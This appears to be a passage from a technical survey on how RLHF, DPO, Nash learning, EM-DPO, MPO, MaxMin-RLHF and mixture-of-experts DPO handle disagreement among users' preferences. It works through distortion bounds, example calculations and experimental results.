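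I think this largely answers the exponential result for RLHF, but its implications for DPO are less clear. The equivalence between RLHF and DPO extends the exponential result to DPO, but it doesn't automatically extend this answer, because DPO has no separate reward scores to clip. The two distributions also often differ in practice, as with Olmo 3's pairs from Qwen3 models. A developer worried about disagreement between users could instead have the reference model write both answers in each pair, though the unavoidable loss of about $b/2$ would remain.

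### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which does not fit a reward. It treats training as a game between two players, who each choose a policy within the KL limit. Both policies answer the same prompt, a random user picks one answer, and the player whose policy wrote it wins. The method looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against every policy the opponent could choose.

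In the example with the cycle, no single answer meets this standard, because each one loses to another 62% of the time. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time meets it, because it wins half of its comparisons against any opponent. If one answer beats every other by majority and there is no KL limit, the method always gives that answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that with real language models, developers approximate the solution through self-play, training the policy against answers from its own earlier versions.

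The guarantee on average utility follows in two steps. Since the Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, it does so against the one with the highest average utility. The second step bounds the logistic curve by straight lines. At $b$ = 5, a user's chance of preferring the Nash policy's answer exceeds one half by at most 1.25 times its utility minus 0.493 times the utility of the other answer. Averaging over users and answers gives

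$$0 \;\le\; 1.25\, U_{\text{Nash}} - 0.493\, U_{\text{best}}$$

so the best policy is at most 2.53 times as good. This equals the lower bound for all methods, which is about $b/2$ when $b$ is large. With one comparison per user, no method can offer a better guarantee. It holds for any reference model, any KL limit and any mix of pairs, as long as every pair appears sometimes. Gölz and colleagues extend it to versions with a KL penalty by comparing the result with policies that stay at least as close to the reference model.

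Nash learning also avoids RLHF's error with X, Y and Z, which came from scoring X and Y mostly by how each did against Z. The KL limit keeps the policy from giving Z often, so the game is mainly between X and Y, and X wins 71% of those comparisons.

Nash learning has a better worst case, but it doesn't improve the result for every population. In the summaries example, the medium summary narrowly beats each of the others, so without a KL limit Nash learning gives only medium summaries, just as DPO does. The loss factor is 1.33, well within the guarantee of 2.07 at that $b$.

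### Winning a majority and raising the average

The Borda count can reject the option that most people prefer, which weakens another defence of RLHF, that it follows the majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red wins seven of the individual comparisons, blue six and green two, so the Borda count picks red, although three of the five prefer blue.

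In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well even though it can violate such majority principles. They show that it respects them under mild assumptions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the key assumption is that a single evaluator labels each comparison. Under that assumption, RLHF picks the answer that beats all the others by majority whenever one exists, which voting theorists call Condorcet consistency. Developers often collect labels this way, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT.

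This changes the verdict on whether RLHF respects majorities, but does not settle how high average utility is. A majority prefers the medium summary to each alternative, yet it has the lowest average utility. In the colour example, the three people who prefer blue to red might prefer it only slightly, while the other two strongly prefer red. Red would then have the higher average utility. Majority preferences may also fail to form a consistent ranking. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a proof that, for general preferences, a Condorcet cycle among the answers becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows.

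### Guarantees for groups

A policy can have the best possible distortion and still give a minority nothing. Suppose 60% of users have a utility of 1 for X and 0 for Y, and the other 40% have the reverse. Always giving X produces an average utility of 0.6, the highest any fixed policy can reach, but leaves everyone in the minority with 0. Nash learning without a KL limit arrives at this policy. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, describing high average utility as necessary but not sufficient when users differ.

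Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to groups of users that a developer names in advance. Their method, GLHF, can give different answers to different people if it knows which groups they belong to. Groups such as teachers, parents and Spanish speakers overlap, and someone in all three can receive only one answer. Running Nash learning once for each group would therefore work only if the groups were separate. Splitting users by every combination of ten groups would create up to 1,024 separate problems, each with little data.

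GLHF instead maintains a policy for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the policies of all the groups she belongs to, collects one comparison from her and uses it to update those policies. After enough comparisons, no fixed policy has a noticeable advantage over the combined one within any of the groups. The argument for Nash learning then applies to each group separately, so at $b$ = 5 every group gets at least 1/2.53 of the average satisfaction that its own best fixed policy would provide.

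The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but small groups require more of it. Reaching the same accuracy for a group with 1% of users takes about ten times as many comparisons in total as for one with 10%. The amount also depends on how the developer picks pairs. With six possible answers, choosing pairs at random takes about three times as many comparisons as always including an answer that the current policy would give.

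Grouping users helps only if group membership is related to their preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if the two are unrelated, no method can improve on the same worst-case factor. At the other extreme, if almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1. In the example with X and Y, if the groups separated users by preference, the policy could give everyone a utility of 1.

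The guarantee applies only to the average satisfaction of each listed group. A dissatisfied minority within a group can still be outweighed by the rest of that group, just as a minority can be in the whole population.

### Losses calculated from people's preferences

The bounds don't measure how much real users lose. Brodkey and colleagues estimated this loss from people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, trained on those comparisons, and measured average utility with held-out ratings. For the group that did worst, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 and GLHF had 1.08. So that group's best fixed choice would have given its members 28% more utility than Nash learning did, which is a real loss but far from the worst cases above. But choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing answers, and their other test used ratings generated by a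 language model.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* examines effects on individuals instead of averages, using people's choices about kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and language-model answers. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from her own choices, then calculated how much she would gain or lose under several methods, relative to choosing at random between the two options in each comparison.

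For the language-model answers, which had 2,387 annotators, RLHF left some people worse off than random choice would have. So did the policy with the highest average utility, so eliminating distortion would not have protected everyone. The researchers also tried requiring that nobody's loss exceed a chosen limit. The best policy under that rule still maximises a weighted average, but gives extra weight to people whose loss would otherwise exceed the limit. Tighter limits lowered average utility further, because of a small number of people whose interests conflicted with almost everyone else's.

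In a random dictatorship, the system picks a person at random and answers as she would prefer. Its worst-case distortion is unlimited, because a majority with a weak preference can outvote a minority that cares a great deal. That pattern did not occur in the same four datasets, so random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible average satisfaction on each. This is relevant to RLHF because, under the paper's assumptions, anonymous RLHF has the same average effect on each person as answering every query with the choice of a randomly picked labeller.

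These calculations describe people's preferences with 5 to 20 features (15 for the language-model answers), so they leave out harm from anything those features don't capture. The researchers also calculated each method's effects without training a language model on the comparisons.

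## Training several policies, or one that adapts to the user

When users want different things, a developer can train a separate policy for each type of user instead of one policy on everyone's comparisons. The developer then has to know each user's type or infer it from the user's choices. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* examines when this inference is possible and introduces EM-DPO, which uses implicit rewards to infer users' types.

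### What a choice between three answers adds

In two-way comparisons, opposite preferences cancel out. If one user has a reward gap of 3 between two answers and another has a gap of −3, their average chance of picking the first answer is exactly 50%, the same as for two users with no preference. The paper uses this to prove that one comparison per user can't identify the mix of preferences in a population, however many users take part.

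Suppose users who want long summaries have rewards of 3 for long summaries, 0 for medium ones and −3 for short ones, and users who want short summaries have the reverse. In one population, 60% want long summaries and 40% want short ones. In another, 20% want long summaries and 80% don't mind about length.

| Choice | 60% want long, 40% want short | 20% want long, 80% don't mind |
|---|---|---|
| Long over medium | 59% | 59% |
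| Medium over short | 59% | 59% |
| Long over short | 60% | 60% |
| Medium, when all three are on offer | 5% | 28% |

The last row differs because people who strongly prefer one extreme or the other rarely pick the middle option, while people who have no preference pick it a third of the time.

For the general result, the paper relies on a theorem by Fox and colleagues about economic models of choice. With enough people, one choice each from three answers determines the distribution of preferences if:

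- each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, and her choices follow the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry model
- the answers' features vary in every direction around zero
- the prompts and answers a person sees don't depend on her preferences
- the distribution of people's weights doesn't have extremely heavy tails (normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify).

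Each person only has to pick a favourite from the three answers, not rank them all. The requirement that the features be known is the hardest to meet with a language model, and the paper leaves more general rewards as an open question.

The abstract extends the negative result to any finite amount of data per user, but the proof covers only one comparison per user. Two comparisons from the same user would be enough to distinguish the populations in the table. In the first population, 55% of people would pick long over medium both times, compared with 38% in the second.

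A developer who wants only the average reward may not need to know the mix, since both populations have the same average rewards. If rewards are linear in known features, two-way comparisons of nearly identical answers are enough to identify the average, because the chance that a user picks one answer over the other is close to one half plus a quarter of the average reward gap between them. The earlier proofs that anonymous comparisons can't identify the best policy on average allow nonlinear rewards.

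### How EM-DPO finds the types

EM-DPO adapts expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting data from several hidden groups. It needs to know which comparisons came from the same annotator, but not which type she belongs to. After the developer chooses the number of types and makes a rough initial grouping, each round has three steps:

1. For each annotator, calculate how probable her recorded choices are under each policy's implicit reward, and convert the results into probabilities that she belongs to each type.
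2. Train each policy with DPO on everyone's comparisons, weighting each annotator's comparisons by her probability of belonging to that type.
3. Set each type's share of the population to the average of these probabilities.

If $\eta_k$ is the current share of type $k$ and $P_k(c_{ij})$ is the probability that policy $k$'s implicit reward gives to annotator $i$'s choice $j$, her probability of belonging to type $k$ is

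$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_\ell \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(c_{ij})}$$

Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, and one annotator has made three choices. The first policy gives those choices probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, with a product of 0.336. The second gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, with a product of 0.1. The probability that she belongs to the first type is 0.336/(0.336 + 0.1), or about 77%, so her comparisons get a weight of 0.77 in training the first policy and 0.23 in training the second.

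The initial grouping matters because identical policies would give every annotator the same probabilities, so training would not make the policies diverge. The researchers grouped annotators with K-means, a simple clustering method, and warn that the result can depend on this initial grouping. If the implicit reward depends too much on particular words, as it did in the tests on paraphrases, EM-DPO may also put two annotators with the same tastes into different types because they saw differently worded answers.

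### Tests with simulated annotators

The researchers trained Mistral 7B on two sets of simulated choices. For the first, they used opinion surveys from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to create 1,500 simulated annotators, who each answered 32 questions according to the distribution of answers in their country. EM-DPO with four types predicted 73.5% of choices correctly, averaged over the countries, while one DPO policy for everyone predicted 73.0%. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points for Britain, the smallest group with 15% of the annotators, and by 1.3 for Pakistan, but fell by 1.7 for Indonesia and 0.7 for Mexico.

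EM-DPO had a clearer lead in the average implicit reward gap between preferred and rejected answers, 1.38 to 1.03. It also beat separate policies trained with known countries, which had a gap of 1.11. The researchers suggest EM-DPO found structure within the countries. But the gap can also grow with more training, and EM-DPO ran for five rounds. The evaluation also gave each country the policy with the largest gap on that country's own test data, an advantage a single policy can't have.

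The second test was designed to make two-way comparisons fail. Simulated annotators chose phrases such as "act wild and crazy" to match their personalities. Two types, each making up 30% of the annotators, had exactly opposite preferences, and each annotator made only one choice.

| Training method | First type | Its opposite | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
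| EM-DPO, choices from two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices from three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate policies, known types and more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Using choices from three phrases instead of two helped the two opposite types, as the theory predicts, although a choice from three also gives more information. Among the methods that weren't told the types, a single policy did best for the third type. Even with three phrases, EM-DPO did far worse than was possible with known types, so training may not find the types even when the data is guaranteed to determine them.

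### Combining the policies for the average user

Once a developer has a good policy for each type, combining them can produce the best single policy for the average reward. Suppose every type's policy is exactly optimal for that type, with the same reference model and the same β. Then $\pi_k$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_k/\beta)$. Raise each policy to the power of its type's population share $w_k$ and multiply:

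$$\prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big)$$

The shares add up to 1, so the reference model appears once. The right side is the optimal policy for the average reward, apart from rescaling, so that policy is the weighted geometric mean of the types' policies, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. In *MPO*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) prove this result and use it to combine DPO policies without further reinforcement learning. In principle, combining the policies this way gives the same result as relabelling the data with averaged rewards, but it doesn't require training another model.

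In the example of three summary lengths, with β = 1 and a reference model that writes each length equally often, the policies are:

| Policy | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Type B | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Type C | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Rescaled geometric mean | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The medium summary is now the least likely, as its average reward requires, whereas DPO on pooled comparisons made it the most likely.

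With real policies, the combined reward contains a weighted average of the errors in the implicit rewards. If three equally weighted policies have independent errors of similar size, the combined error is about 42% smaller than each one. An error they share, such as a bias towards long answers, doesn't shrink. A small β magnifies the effect of errors. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.2 in a reward gap changes the odds between two answers by a factor of 7.4. Unanimous choices within a user type are especially harmful, because if one type always rejects an answer, that type's perfectly fitted DPO policy gives it zero probability, and so does the geometric mean of the policies, however much the other types want it.

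The geometric mean is also hard to compute for long answers, because rescaling it requires a sum over every possible answer. Combining the policies' next-token probabilities at each step avoids this sum but gives a different policy. Suppose β is 1 and an answer has two possible openings. The first can lead to either of two endings. Type A gives one ending a reward of 4 and the other 0, and type B does the reverse. After the second opening, both types give a reward of 2.5 whatever the ending. If the reference model gives all the options equal probability, the best policy for the average reward uses the first opening 38% of the time. Combining next-token probabilities uses it 70% of the time, because each type's policy gives that opening the probability it would have if that type's favourite ending usually followed.

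### Protecting the worst-off type

The average can leave a small group badly served. EM-DPO's second stage therefore trains a single policy to minimise the regret of the type that loses most. A type's regret is the reward it would get from its own policy minus the reward it gets from the shared one:

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k}\big[\hat r_k(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r_k(x,y)\big]$$

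Implicit rewards are enough to calculate regret, because the constant that comparisons can't determine cancels in the subtraction. The researchers tested a method that trains a policy with weighted DPO for a few batches, measures the regret of each annotator type, gives more weight to annotators from the types with the most regret, and repeats.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead maximises the reward of the group with the lowest reward. It assigns each annotator to the single explicit reward model that best fits her choices, retrains the reward models, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. During reinforcement learning, each update improves the policy for the group whose expected reward is currently lowest.

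These two aims favour different people in the summaries example. The table uses β = 1 and includes the KL penalty.

| Rule | Short | Medium | Long | Reward for A and B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pooled comparisons | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 1.66 | 0.34 |
| Highest average reward | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 1.74 | 0.26 |
| Highest reward for the worst-off type | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
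| Smallest regret for the worst-off type | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| A separate policy for each type | – | – | – | 3.79 | 0.58 |

Type C has the lowest reward under every shared policy, so the max-min rule gives everyone type C's own policy. Types A and B lose the most compared with what they could have had, so the regret rule favours them and does not take type C into account. The max-min result also depends on the zero point of each type's rewards, which comparisons don't determine. Adding 5 to all of type C's rewards would make the max-min rule produce the same policy as the regret rule.

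Wang and colleagues recognise this problem and normalise each reward before applying the max-min rule. They subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$, which leaves the implicit reward. The subtracted term is the best score a type can achieve on the RLHF objective, so the normalised rule minimises the worst regret, measured after the KL penalty. But regret still depends on the scale of people's rewards, so a type that chooses more consistently will appear to have more at stake.

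### Who gained in the experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues first showed that a small group can lose out when everybody shares one reward model. They had GPT-4 simulate two groups with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first of these groups was ten times as large as the second, the model predicted 72% of the larger group's choices and only 42% of the smaller group's, which is worse than guessing.

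They then trained Tülu 2 7B and compared its answers with those of the original model. These are average win rates over three pairs of groups, again judged by GPT-4:

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The second group gained and the first lost nothing. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe the training data for their clustering as evenly split between the groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. In that comparison, the second group gained about 4 points. Each test used only 50 prompts, so differences of that size could be due to chance.

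In the survey experiment with four countries, the regret method lowered the worst regret from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73 without raising any type's regret. In the personality experiment, it lowered the worst regret from 4.14 to 3.44 but raised another type's from 1.46 to 1.74. The researchers calculated these figures from the implicit rewards of the types that EM-DPO had inferred, so the figures show that the method achieved its objective, but not that the simulated annotators would have been more satisfied.

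Wang and colleagues tested their combined policies on Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained three DPO policies, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and chose the weights by the normalised max-min rule. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare the combined policies' answers with the reference model's.

| Policy, β = 0.5 | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for that aim | 56.1% | 54.3% | 62.2% |
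| Combined with MPO | 54.9% | 53.1% | 57.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1% | 53.8% | 54.8% |

The combined policy lost about 1 point to each of the first two specialists and 5 to the humour specialist, but it beat the reference model on every aim. But at β = 0.1 it did worse than the reference model on helpfulness, winning only 46.3% of the time. That fits the expectation that a small β magnifies errors, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The error bound doesn't help identify the cause, because it covers mistakes in estimating the weights and assumes that the specialists are optimal.

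### Adapting to the prompt or the user

The rules above produce one policy for everybody. Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, keep several "experts" and mix their probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\,\pi_k(y \mid x)$$

This is an ordinary average instead of a geometric one, so an answer with high probability under one expert keeps a fair share of the probability even if the others never produce it. Mix-DPO uses the same weights for every prompt, while MoE-DPO uses a small gating network to set them according to the prompt. The experts can be separate models or, to save memory, share most of one model and differ only in their output layers.

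Both methods estimate which expert fits each comparison separately, whereas EM-DPO combines all of an annotator's choices. One choice carries little information. If one expert gives it a probability of 0.7 and another 0.4, there is a 64% chance that the first is the right match. Ten such choices by the same person would raise this to 99.6%. Because Mix-DPO treats comparisons separately, it also couldn't distinguish the two populations in the first table.

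Bohne and colleagues tested Mix-DPO by training GPT-2 to write film reviews that were positive, informative and grammatical. With a shared model, the mixture scored higher than ordinary DPO on sentiment (0.654 to 0.610) and grammar (0.241 to 0.216), but lower on informativeness (0.326 to 0.363). The experts specialised only slightly. Their average weights on their own kind of data were about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, close to an equal split.

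One experiment used MoE-DPO to train a model to write positive reviews of either films or books. The sentiment score rose from 0.603 to 0.639 for films and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. Improving one kind of review did not make the other worse, but here the prompt gave clues about which expert to use. Two people who want summaries of different lengths may type the same request, and the prompt would then give no such clues. Bohne and colleagues propose also giving the gating network information about the user, but these experiments used only the prompt.

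Real users' tastes are harder to recover than the labels in these simulations. Brodkey and colleagues did use people's own ratings to test adapting to known groups, but the ratings covered only four coffees.

### Reasons to keep one policy

A deployed system often has no information about a new user, and guessing her type wrong can greatly reduce her reward. In the summaries example, a type A user who receives type B's policy gets an average reward of only 0.12, compared with 1.74 from the policy for the average user. The system can instead combine the types' policies with a geometric mean, weighting each policy by the current probability that she is that type. If she is 80% likely to be type A and 10% likely to be each of the others, the combined policy writes long summaries 85% of the time. The weights can start at the population's shares and change as she makes choices. This method still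 needs every type's policy in memory, and EM-DPO's memory use grows in proportion to the number of types.

Learning about each person also takes data. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* shows that two-way comparisons can reveal one person's linear reward, but only if that person makes at least as many suitably varied comparisons as there are features. For a realistic language model, that could be thousands. Sorting people into a few types reduces the data needed from each person but ignores differences within each type. When a preference is easy to state, such as wanting a short summary, the simplest solution may be for the user to ask for it, since a single policy can learn to follow such requests.

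We don't want separate policies for disagreements about truth or safety, such as one for people who prefer false answers. EM-DPO groups annotators by whatever distinguishes their choices, which may include how carefully they check facts. Zhang and colleagues found that overlooked mistakes may explain some disagreements, so a group could consist partly of careless annotators.

A developer can guard against this by including the same standards in every type's reward. Suppose each reward subtracts 6 for a dangerous answer. The geometric mean keeps the full penalty because its weights add up to 1, and at β = 1 this cuts the odds of the dangerous answer by a factor of about 400. If only one of three equally weighted policies has the penalty in its reward, the combined penalty is 2 and the factor is about 7. Wang and colleagues use a separate policy for harmlessness in this way, and when they left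 it out of the combination, the harmlessness score fell from above the reference model's to slightly below it.
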